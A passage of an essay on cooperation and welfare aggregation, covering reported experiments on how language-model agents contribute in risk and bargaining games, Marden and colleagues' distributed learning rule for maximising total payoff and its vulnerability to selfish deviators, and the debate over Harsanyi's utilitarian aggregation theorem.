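### Paying when it helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the incentives. Six players each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. Players kept only what they hadn't paid in, and if the pool ended below 120 units, they lost that too with probability p.

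If p is 0, contributing can't help anyone. If p is 0.1, members of a group that contributes nothing keep 36 units each on average, while members of a group that meets the target in equal shares keep 20. If p is 0.9, members of the group that contributes nothing keep 4 on average, and those who meet the target still keep 20.

The table shows the average total each player paid when all six were copies of one model. The first column uses a neutral prompt with no stated goal, and the other columns use prompts which add that only the player's own final cash payoff matters.

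| Model | No risk, no goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best equal payment* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With no goal, four of the five models gave up nearly half of their money or more to protect against a risk that didn't exist. Neither selfishness nor concern for others can explain this. It isn't even cooperation, since it makes nobody better off. The selfish goal removed most of these payments for three of the four. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid much less at low risk than at high risk, as a self-interested player should. (Claude and Gemini may simply have been very cautious at 10% risk.)

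When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they still contributed about the same amount. The researchers suggest that an equal split may be a natural default, or that developers' later training encourages models to contribute their share. If the second explanation is right, the developers put the cooperation there. A company might use any of the five models tested to run many agents at once, and stronger models may respond better to incentives.

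### What the models had already read

Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about fairness and decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma. The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained were not given any text, so they must have learned to cooperate by playing the games.

A language model may have learned from its training text that selfish players do well to cooperate when they will meet again. Its cooperation would then still depend on the structure of the game, as it would for an economist who had read Axelrod, though the model would not have worked out the strategy itself. But the training text may also have given the model a habit of cooperating in situations that look familiar, whatever the payoffs. Because of this concern, Li and Shirado did not tell their models that the game was repeated.

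One way to tell these apart is to change a well-known game so that the usual behaviour no longer maximises a player's score. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using an ultimatum game over 100 points. Rejecting an offer normally leaves both players with nothing, but here it gave the responder 40 points, so a selfish responder should refuse anything lower. Of 12 models, only R1-Distill, the one specially trained in reasoning, reliably did so. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly people's threshold in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10.

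Bin Tareaf also found that details with no bearing on the payoffs can greatly affect cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to the best current models.

A fixed habit can't explain what Tewolde and colleagues found, because the same models with the same instruction defected without a mechanism and cooperated with one. Nor does simple recall of the prisoner's dilemma, which they suspect is over-represented in training text. Repetition secured 77% of the possible gain in that game but 89% in the trust game, in a version that they believe nobody had tried on AI agents before. (It secured only about a third in the other two games.)

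But the models didn't cooperate more when they had a stronger incentive to. People cooperate more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the chance of another round rises, but the models' average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 when that chance was 70%, 80% and 90%. With the simpler kind of reputation, payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance rose. The models may have identified the game as repeated and played the way players are supposed to in one, without calculating whether this would raise their scores. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test a chance below 70%. A chance below one half would be a better test, because cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium in this game and a self-interested model should defect.

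## Can a learning rule maximise total welfare when no agent is told about it?

Selfish Q-learners usually end up defecting in the running game, but agents with no more information can learn to cooperate with a different learning rule. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) describes a rule for agents that know only their own past actions and payoffs, and can't communicate or see the total payoff. If all the agents follow it, the group spends nearly all its time, in the long run, on the outcome with the highest total payoff.

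The motivating example was a wind farm, where a turbine that takes more energy from the wind leaves less for the turbines behind it. The farm can therefore lose power if each turbine maximizes its own output. Engineers don't understand the airflow well enough to calculate the best settings, or to give each turbine a difference reward for what it adds.

### Moods and experiments

The rule needs payoffs of at least 0 and below 1. Dividing the running game's payoffs by 4 gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Each agent remembers a benchmark, which is an action and the payoff it brought, and has one of two "moods", which are just labels for two ways of choosing. In each round:

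1. A *content* agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with a tiny probability ε^c it experiments with another. A *discontent* agent picks an action at random. Here ε is a small number and c is at least the number of agents.
2. If a content agent's action and payoff both match its benchmark, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise the agent takes its latest action and payoff, u, as its new benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), and discontent if not.

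At ε = 0.01, an agent has about a 32% chance of accepting a payoff of 0.75, a 10% chance of accepting 0.5, about a 3% chance of accepting 0.25 and a 1% chance of accepting 0.

Suppose Row and Column are both cooperating and content, with c = 2. Each experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. When Row tries defecting, Column's payoff falls to 0 and Column almost certainly becomes discontent. Column then picks its moves at random, which soon disturbs Row's payoff too. Both then pick moves at random until they settle on an outcome again.

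Row itself becomes discontent about two times in three after its experiment, although its payoff has just gone up. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, call this behaviour unintuitive. One would not expect it from an agent trying to raise its own payoff.

### Why the sum appears

Two discontent agents decide independently whether to accept an outcome, so the chance that both accept is the product of their separate chances:

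ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2−(u₁+u₂))

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the sum of the payoffs appears although neither agent calculated it. With n agents and a total payoff of W, the chance is ε^(n−W). In the running game this gives:

| Outcome | Scaled payoffs | Total | Chance that both accept | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | ε^1 | 1 in 100 |
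| One defects | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | ε^1.25 | 1 in 316 |
| Both defect | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | ε^1.5 | 1 in 1,000 |

All the outcomes are about equally hard to leave, because a single experiment can disrupt any of them. The time the group spends in each therefore depends on how easily the agents accept it. The group spends about 3 times as long in mutual cooperation as in an outcome where only one agent defects when ε = 0.01, and about 10 times as long when ε = 0.0001. The ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks.

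A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the group spends in it stays above zero as ε approaches zero. To find these states, Marden and colleagues add up the exponents along the easiest set of routes to each state from all the others. The state with the lowest sum is stochastically stable. For mutual cooperation in the running game, each of the other three outcomes must first collapse into discontent. Each collapse takes one experiment, so together they add 3 × 2 = 6 when c = 2. Moving from discontent to mutual cooperation adds another 2 − 1 = 1, for a sum of 7. The sum is 7.25 for either lone defection, 7.5 for mutual defection and 8 for general discontent, so only mutual cooperation is stochastically stable.

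Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and the agents can't sustain it with threats as in the folk theorem, because they can't see what the others do. Whether they cooperate depends on the details of the learning rule. Marden and colleagues adapted theirs from one by Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young, in which an agent that tries a new action keeps it only if its payoff rises. That earlier rule selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which in this game is mutual defection.

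The guarantee also applies only to the very long run. At ε = 0.0001 and c = 2, each agent experiments about once in 100 million rounds. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) tests the rule on a game with ten agents and random payoffs. Even with the best ε tested, the group spent a negligible share of 10 billion rounds at the best outcome, and its average total payoff was about 11% below the maximum.

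The paper's own method is faster but relies on communication between agents. The agents first act at random for many rounds. After each round, each agent broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise. By the same algebra, the probability that they all broadcast a 1 is ε^(n−W). Each agent then commits to the action that most often coincided with a round of all 1s.

### Interdependent games

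The proof requires the game to be *interdependent*. This means that however one divides the agents into two groups, and whatever everyone is doing, either group can alter the payoff of at least one agent in the other by changing its own moves. Otherwise discontent might not spread, and some agents could stay content with an outcome that is bad for the rest.

Marden and colleagues give an example in which Row affects Column but Column can't affect Row:

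| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The highest total payoff is 1, when both play B. But Row gets 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B whatever Column does, so Column's discontent doesn't affect Row's payoff. Row settles on A, Column plays its best response, and the total is 0.75.

The running game is interdependent, because each player's move always changes the other's payoff. A wind farm might not be, if the front row of turbines affects the back row but not the other way round. Changing wind is another difficulty, because the theorem assumes steady wind and a turbine that measures only its own output can't tell a change in the wind from a change in its neighbours' settings. Taupin and colleagues adapt a related rule to random payoffs by having agents repeat each action for a while, average the results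 and ignore small differences.

### One player who doesn't follow the rule

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens if all players but one follow the rule. In the simplest cases, that player acts at random or always makes the same move, as a faulty turbine might.

If one player acts at random, the others never settle, and every outcome occurs equally often. In the running example, each player would then average 1.5, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

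A stubborn player can lower total welfare even if its fixed move is the one that maximum welfare requires. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If Row always cooperates, Column gets 0.5 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting, and it settles on defecting. The learning rule leads Column to cooperate only because defecting normally upsets Row, and a stubborn Row doesn't react.

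With three players, a stubborn player can also stop one of the others from affecting the other's payoff. In Shah and Marden's example, once player 3 is stuck on one move, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever player 2 does. Player 1 settles on B, so player 2 loses a payoff of 0.9 and is left with 0.1.

No other learning rule can fix this if agents still see only their own actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden construct a second game in which player 1's choice of A no longer helps player 2, so B is the right move. With player 3 stuck, player 1 receives exactly the same payoffs in both games. Player 1 can't tell which game it is in, so any rule must fail in one of them.

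### Selfish players have better rules

A selfish player can do more than disrupt the group. Shah and Marden add a parameter b, between 0 and 1, so that an agent accepts a payoff with probability ε^(b(1−u)). If everyone has the same b, the group still maximizes the plain total. If Row's b is different from the others', the group maximizes

(the others' total) + (Row's b ÷ the others' b) × (Row's payoff)

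In their dilemma, suppose both players start with b = 1/2, which leads to mutual cooperation. If Row raises its b to 1, its payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation now scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the outcome in which Row alone defects scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The group settles on the second, and Row gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. (In the running game, Row's weight would have to be above 2.)

Row gains by becoming more selective. At ε = 0.01, a Row with b = 1/2 accepts a payoff of 0.5 half as often as a payoff of 0.8, while a Row with b = 1 accepts it only a quarter as often. The pair therefore gets stuck less often at outcomes that are mediocre for Row.

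If Column's b is already 1, Row can't outweigh it this way, but Row can switch to another rule. Shah and Marden describe one under which a player abandons poor payoffs quickly and good ones rarely. With their example's numbers and ε = 0.01, Row has about a one in three chance per round of giving up on a payoff of 0.5, but only about a one in 800 chance of giving up on 0.8. If the other players follow the original rule, Row's new rule guarantees that the group settles on an outcome that is best for Row.

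They also prove that every rule of this kind is open to selfish deviation. Suppose a rule uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs, and always leads to the highest total in interdependent games. Row can follow the rule but feed it false payoffs, replacing 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. The other agents cannot detect this, so the group maximizes the false total. That total is 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when Row alone defects, so the group settles on Row defecting alone, and Row again gets its 0.8. This is much like exaggerating one's value for a project, but here there are no VCG payments to deter it.

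In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) had already proved something similar for learning rules that lead to Nash equilibrium. In one of his games, a player called Rowena gets 13 at the only equilibrium. Her opponent's rule can't depend on her payoffs, so if she plays as though they were different, her opponent adapts to that play and she gets 15.

So we can't explain the cooperation by saying that self-interested agents would choose to learn this way. Someone has to install the rule in all of them. This isn't a problem when one owner controls the whole wind farm, but it would be if the turbines had competing owners.

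### The welfare function in the exponent

Each agent's rule uses only its own payoffs, so each passes the test for a prosocial term. Suppose we cut Column's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0.5. (Cutting it to 0, as before, would stop the game from being interdependent.) Row's rule stays the same, but mutual cooperation now totals 2.5, while a lone defection totals 3, so the group moves to the outcomes in which one player defects. The group acts as though it had an objective that counts everyone's payoffs, although no agent in it has one.

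The acceptance formula determines that objective. For a close variant of the rule, Taupin and colleagues replace 1 − u in the exponent with a more general function F(u), which must stay within certain limits and never increase with u. If no outcome gives everyone the maximum payoff, the group settles on the outcome with the lowest sum of F(u). This is the same as maximising the total payoff when F is a straight line, but a curved F gives a different objective.

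In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) explicitly choose what the group maximises. Their agents exchange signals, and the formula for sending one contains a weight for each agent and a function of its payoff. Using the payoff itself makes the group maximise the sum of payoffs, and using its logarithm makes the group maximise the product. For example, payoffs of 0.8 and 0.1 have a higher sum than 0.4 and 0.4, but a lower product. In simulations of one game with seven agents and 2,187 possible outcomes, the same procedure approached the best result by whichever measure they had chosen.

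A different kind of rule can favour the worst-off agent. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) describes agents that watch each other's moves and form beliefs about them, which they are more likely to abandon when their own payoff is low. One agent abandoning its beliefs is enough to unsettle the group, so the least satisfied agent matters most, and the group settles on the approximate equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, every agent has to accept an outcome, so their chances of accepting multiply and the outcome depends on the sum of their payoffs. Both rules could run on the same game, so the difference comes from how the designers built them.

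The weights are harder to spot when they are in the scaling. Dividing both players' payoffs by 4 treats a point for Row as equal to a point for Column. Dividing Row's by 40 instead gives Column's points ten times the weight of Row's, so the group learns to let Column exploit Row. Setting Row's b to one-tenth of Column's would lead to the same outcome.

The structure contributes something, because independent random choices add up the payoffs without anyone collecting them. But the designer decides what gets added and in what units. This is easy on a wind farm, where every turbine's output is measured in watts and the owner wants as many as possible. People's utilities have no common unit, so a designer who applied the rule to people would have to choose a scale for each person.

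## Does Harsanyi's theorem derive the sum of utilities or assume it?

Whoever installs the wind-farm rule chooses what the group will maximise, and could choose something other than the sum. The economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone ranking outcomes for a group has much less choice. In articles from 1953 and 1955, he set out to prove that a rational and impartial ranking must add up people's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) credit these articles with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

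*Utilitarianism* holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on everyone. But Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing in particular, and little more in John Stuart Mill. If Harsanyi's proof justifies summing without relying on ethical premises, the formula for a group's good comes from the structure of rational choice and doesn't have to be specified as a value.

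### Measuring utility with gambles

Harsanyi used von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent a person's preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate them with an example about fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give these the utilities 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for her. The value of any gamble is then its *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

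This works if Ann's preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** she can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks one gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- **Continuity:** nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence:** if she prefers one gamble to another, adding the same chance of some third gamble to both doesn't change her preference.

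The choice of fruits for 0 and 1 is arbitrary, which is why these utilities have no natural zero or unit.

### The Aggregation Theorem

Imagine an observer who ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, by how good they are for a group. Harsanyi's *Aggregation Theorem* of 1955 needs three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the four conditions above.
- The observer's ranking satisfies them too.
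- The observer's ranking respects the *Pareto principle*. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, the observer ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for somebody.

It follows that the observer ranks gambles by the expected value of

W = a × (Ann's utility) + b × (Bob's utility)

with a positive weight for each person, and similarly for larger groups. (Harsanyi's original version required only that the observer be indifferent whenever everybody else is, which also allows zero or negative weights.)

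None of the three conditions mentions addition, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows where it comes from. Let each person's worst outcome have a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Let W(x, y) be the observer's utility for an outcome worth x to Ann and y to Bob, with W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two gambles on a fair coin. The "together" gamble leads to (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The "apart" gamble leads to (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails.
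2. Ann has an even chance of x in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of y. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the observer is too.
3. The observer maximises expected utility, so ½W(x, y) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y). Doubling both sides gives W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).
4. For Ann, x is exactly as good as a gamble with probability x of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob gets 0 either way. By the Pareto principle again, W(x, 0) = x × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, y) = y × W(0, 1).
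5. So W(x, y) = ax + by, where a is W(1, 0) and b is W(0, 1).

The proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur with any result for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi didn't state until 1992. Other authors have proved the theorem without it, but the weights may then not be unique.

In the running game, the observer ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection whatever the weights, but the Pareto principle already implies this ranking. As with the wind-farm rule, the outcome in which Row alone defects ranks first if Row's weight is more than twice Column's. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether mutual cooperation is the best outcome.

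### The Impartial Observer argument

Harsanyi's 1953 argument is about someone who doesn't know who they will be. This observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In a group of n people, every outcome becomes a gamble with n equally likely results, and its expected utility is the average of n numbers. (John Rawls later made a similar thought experiment famous, but concluded that people in this position would put the worst-off first.)

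The argument also needs the premise that an observer who was certain to be Ann would rank gambles exactly as Ann does. Harsanyi calls this the *principle of acceptance*. It determines how the observer compares one result for Ann with another, but not how the observer compares Ann's life with Bob's.

Suppose the observer places Ann's worst and best outcomes at 0.2 and 0.8 and Bob's at 0 and 1. Moving from worst to best then adds 0.6 in Ann's place and 1 in Bob's. The average is

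½ × (0.2 + 0.6 × Ann's utility) + ½ × (Bob's utility)

so Bob's utility has more weight than Ann's, although the observer is equally likely to be either of them. Harsanyi thought that impersonal preferences led to the plain average without any additional ethical premise, as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out. But equal chances of being each person don't put their utilities on a common scale. The observer has to do that by judging, for example, whether it is worse to be Ann at her worst or Bob at his.

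### Doubling one person's utilities

The same gap in the Aggregation Theorem is easy to see with numbers. Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, while option Y gives each of them 4. Now double all of Bob's utilities:

| | Option X | Option Y | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original utilities** | 10 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | X |
| **Bob's utilities doubled** | 10 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Y |

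As when we multiplied Column's payoffs by ten, Bob's preferences haven't changed, but the option with the higher sum has.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an observer who halves Bob's weight when his numbers double will still rank X first. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for any choice of scales. One can also build the weights into the scales, as with the wind-farm rule, so an unweighted sum doesn't show that everybody counts equally.

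Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, describe a similar reversal for two groups of equal size voting on a policy. In one group, 90% gain 1 and 10% lose 1. In the other, 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1. Adding the two groups' averages gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the policy should go ahead. If the second group cares three times as much, the total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and it should not. We can't tell from data on people's choices which scale is right, so they conclude that the planner or analyst has to choose it.

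Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a sum of utilities requires comparing the size of one person's gain with the size of another's, but not who is better off overall. A person's choices between gambles can show which of her own gains is larger. If Ann gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′, she prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. But her choices between her own gambles don't show how her gain compares with Bob's.

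Harsanyi believed that we can make these comparisons from what we know about people. For example, somebody with a spare concert ticket tries to work out which friend would enjoy the concert most. We could calculate the answer if we knew the psychological laws that explain why people's tastes differ, and Harsanyi argued that our mistakes don't make the question meaningless. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all such comparisons are nonsense, but it makes the comparison depend on knowledge about Ann and Bob that isn't in the theorem's three conditions.

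An extra condition can make the weights equal. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem for an observer who faces many possible sets of utility functions. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) takes a similar approach and adds *anonymity*, which requires that swapping two people's utilities make no difference to the ranking. The observer then gives everybody the same weight, and so would switch from X to Y when Bob's numbers double. That switch makes sense only if the new numbers contain new information about how Bob compares with Ann. Anonymity is a plausible principle of fairness, but it can't supply that information.

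### What does it mean to presuppose a value?

People who say that Harsanyi's theorem presupposes its values may have any of three complaints in mind:

- The conclusion was already contained in the premises.
- The premises are themselves ethical.
- The theorem is about utility, and Harsanyi simply assumed that utility measures well-being.

The complaint that the premises already contain the conclusion applies to every valid proof. The axioms of arithmetic imply that two FairBots cooperate, yet the experts Critch asked didn't see it at first. Someone can also accept all three of Harsanyi's conditions without noticing that they lead to a weighted sum. The complaint would be a good objection if one of the conditions only restated the conclusion, so that nobody could have a reason to accept it without already believing in sums. The Pareto principle doesn't do this, since many people who reject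 utilitarianism find it attractive.

### Are the premises ethical?

The Pareto principle is clearly an ethical premise. Harsanyi presented it as a form of individualism that excludes the separate interests of a state and impersonal cultural values. Anyone who thinks a forest or a tradition matters apart from its effects on people has a reason to reject it.

Even the exact wording of the theorem's Pareto condition involves a value. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people. The paper uses only the indifference version of the condition, under which the agent must be indifferent between two options if everyone it serves is. Pitis prefers this version because it leaves the agent free to choose the option a sociopath dislikes when everyone else is indifferent.

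People who care about equality may object to the Pareto principle when it applies to gambles. When x and y are both 1 in the proof, the "together" gamble gives Ann and Bob the same result on either side of the coin, while the "apart" gamble always gives one of them everything and the other nothing. Each person's chances are the same in both gambles, so the principle requires the observer to be indifferent between them. Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself could reasonably prefer the "together" gamble.

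D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that, for an observer who considers only people's utilities, independence is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we multiply everybody's utilities by the same positive number and add any constant to each person's. Social choice theorists use that requirement to express the idea that gains are comparable between people. In this setting, independence is therefore equivalent to an assumption about comparing people, even though it may look like a rule for consistent gambling with no ethical content.

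The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence in 1967 on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need a medicine, and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann leads to utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to Bob leads to (0, 1). An observer with equal weights ranks these outcomes equally. By independence, tossing a coin is as good as either, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Yet many people think the coin toss is better than giving the dose to Ann, because it gives Bob a chance. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi against other critics but call this sort of objection weighty.

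A defender can reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss might be worth 0.1 to Bob instead of 0, which would make the toss the better option. This is a reasonable way to keep independence, but we can then no longer combine outcomes and probabilities freely, as the proof requires. For example, "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" can't be part of a gamble in which Ann was certain to get it.

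Harsanyi also used a theorem by Marcus Fleming that doesn't involve gambles. It assumes that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which outcome is better. The observer can then divide what each person might receive into steps of equal moral value and rank outcomes by the total number of steps. But the observer has already compared Ann's gains with Bob's in deciding which steps are equal.

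### When people disagree about the facts

The Aggregation Theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They can each have 6 units of utility for certain, or they can bet, with 10 for Ann if it rains, 10 for Bob if it doesn't, and nothing for the loser. Each expects 9 from the bet, so both prefer it. But an observer who weights them equally values the bet at 10 and the certain outcome at 12, whatever the chance of rain. The observer must therefore either violate the Pareto principle or stop ranking options by the sum of utilities.

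Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because for any positive weights and any forecast, we can choose stakes at which Ann and Bob both want to bet and the observer objects. Pitis credits Desai and colleagues with noting that the theorem fails in such cases, and suggests judging everybody's preferences by one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. Mongin and d'Aspremont, as Greaves reports, argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. This seems right when the observer knows more than Ann and Bob. But the observer then overrules an agreement between the only two people affected, which is a strange way to apply a principle that Harsanyi based on individualism.

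Combining objectives that discount the future at different rates causes a related problem. Pitis imagines an agent that adds up two objectives, play, worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00 in total, always working is worth 3.00, and playing today then working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three options. Pitis proves that, under a few technical conditions, an agent that combines objectives with different discount factors cannot both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and keep its plans consistent, unless its rewards depend on its past actions.

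### Does utility measure well-being?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted that the theorem was valid but denied that it supported utilitarianism, and John Weymark formalized the criticism. They argued that Harsanyi had shown how to add the numbers that describe people's choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add well-being.

The two can differ. Suppose that 10, 0, 4 and 4 in the earlier example are amounts of well-being that we can compare between people, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being:

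| | Option X (10, 0) | Option Y (4, 4) | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total well-being** | 10 | 8 | X |
| **Total utility** | 3.16 + 0 = 3.16 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Y |

An observer who adds these utilities is a *prioritarian*, someone who gives more weight to a gain in well-being when the person who receives it is worse off. The square root also makes each person cautious. Ann prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the certain 4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.58. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the right attitude to risk within one life also determines the right attitude to inequality between lives, a connection that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider important even if Sen is right.

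To get utilitarianism this way, utility has to rise in proportion to well-being. It would then be just as good for Ann to take an even chance of doubling her well-being or losing it all as to keep what she has, which is hard to believe. If the observer also counts two outcomes as equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being, the same attitude to risk must be right for everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find this incredible.

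Weymark added that the linear formula is partly a convention. If we replace each person's utility with its square, the new numbers rank outcomes the same way, but the observer's formula becomes a sum of square roots. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked. But he didn't think it gave a compelling reason to treat utility as the kind of measure utilitarianism needs.

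Greaves replies that Harsanyi couldn't have changed the meaning of "well-being", because the word had no exact meaning to change. We can tell which of two cube-shaped packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. Similarly, Bentham and Mill could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but had no settled way to measure how much better. On this view, Harsanyi chose one way to make the word precise and then proved that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his conditions.

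The alternatives also have problems. One could count just-noticeable steps in pleasure, but the steps might not matter equally. One could measure the firing of neurons, but that would work only if happiness depended on it. Or one could ask how many people's small gains are as good as one person's large gain, but as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, that assumes addition from the start.

Greaves has a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but it covers only measurement within one life, and Greaves accepts that the theorem leads at most to a *weighted* sum. Once an observer has accepted the conditions and settled the weights, this dispute affects whether we should describe the observer as maximising total well-being or as giving priority to the worse-off, but it can't change which option is best.

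Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting with a traditional utilitarian who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They assume this person can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that utility must then be proportional to well-being, apart from an added constant.

In the square-root example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) are equally good by total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum of the square roots to give the same ranking. Since (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, the two weights must be equal. But the square roots add up to 4.47 for (5, 5) and 3.16 for the other two, so (5, 5) would have to be better. This contradicts the ranking by total well-being, so utility can't be the square root of well-being.

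This reply is sound for someone who is already a utilitarian about outcomes that involve no risk. A prioritarian has no reason to accept that starting point, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen, not establishing utilitarianism. Greaves also doubts that the starting point is meaningful. If "well-being" has no precise meaning apart from gambles, there are no independent amounts of it for the traditional utilitarian to add.

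### What a conditional proof still achieves

Harsanyi's theorem derives the addition of utilities. It assumes that only individuals' interests count, that a good ranking of gambles for a group satisfies the same conditions as one person's, and that everybody agrees on the probabilities. It doesn't establish equal weights or a common scale for those utilities. Harsanyi therefore didn't derive a formula for the common good from rationality alone.

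The derivation is still valuable because it limits which views one can hold together. Someone may prefer option Y because its product of utilities is higher (16 against 0). If they want to rank all outcomes by this product, they can't accept all three of Harsanyi's conditions and have to say which one they reject. An egalitarian can reject the Pareto principle for gambles, and someone who agrees with Diamond can reject independence for the observer. Other people can then examine the consequences of that choice, which is better than only disagreeing about whether to add utilities.

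Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the main question is now what to add up, not whether to add. That is fair for anyone who accepts the theorem's conditions, since they still have to decide how large a gain for Bob makes up for a given loss to Ann. It is too strong as a general conclusion, because Diamond's objection is reasonable and people often disagree about probabilities.

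## What decides between the sum, the product and the minimum?

Suppose Ann and Bob must accept one of three outcomes, which give them these utilities:

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| **Y** | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| **Z** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The sum ranks X first, the product Y and the minimum Z. The Pareto principle doesn't help, because no outcome is better than another for both people. Harsanyi's conditions favour a weighted sum, but anyone who rejects one of them needs another way to choose.

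### Arrow's theorem

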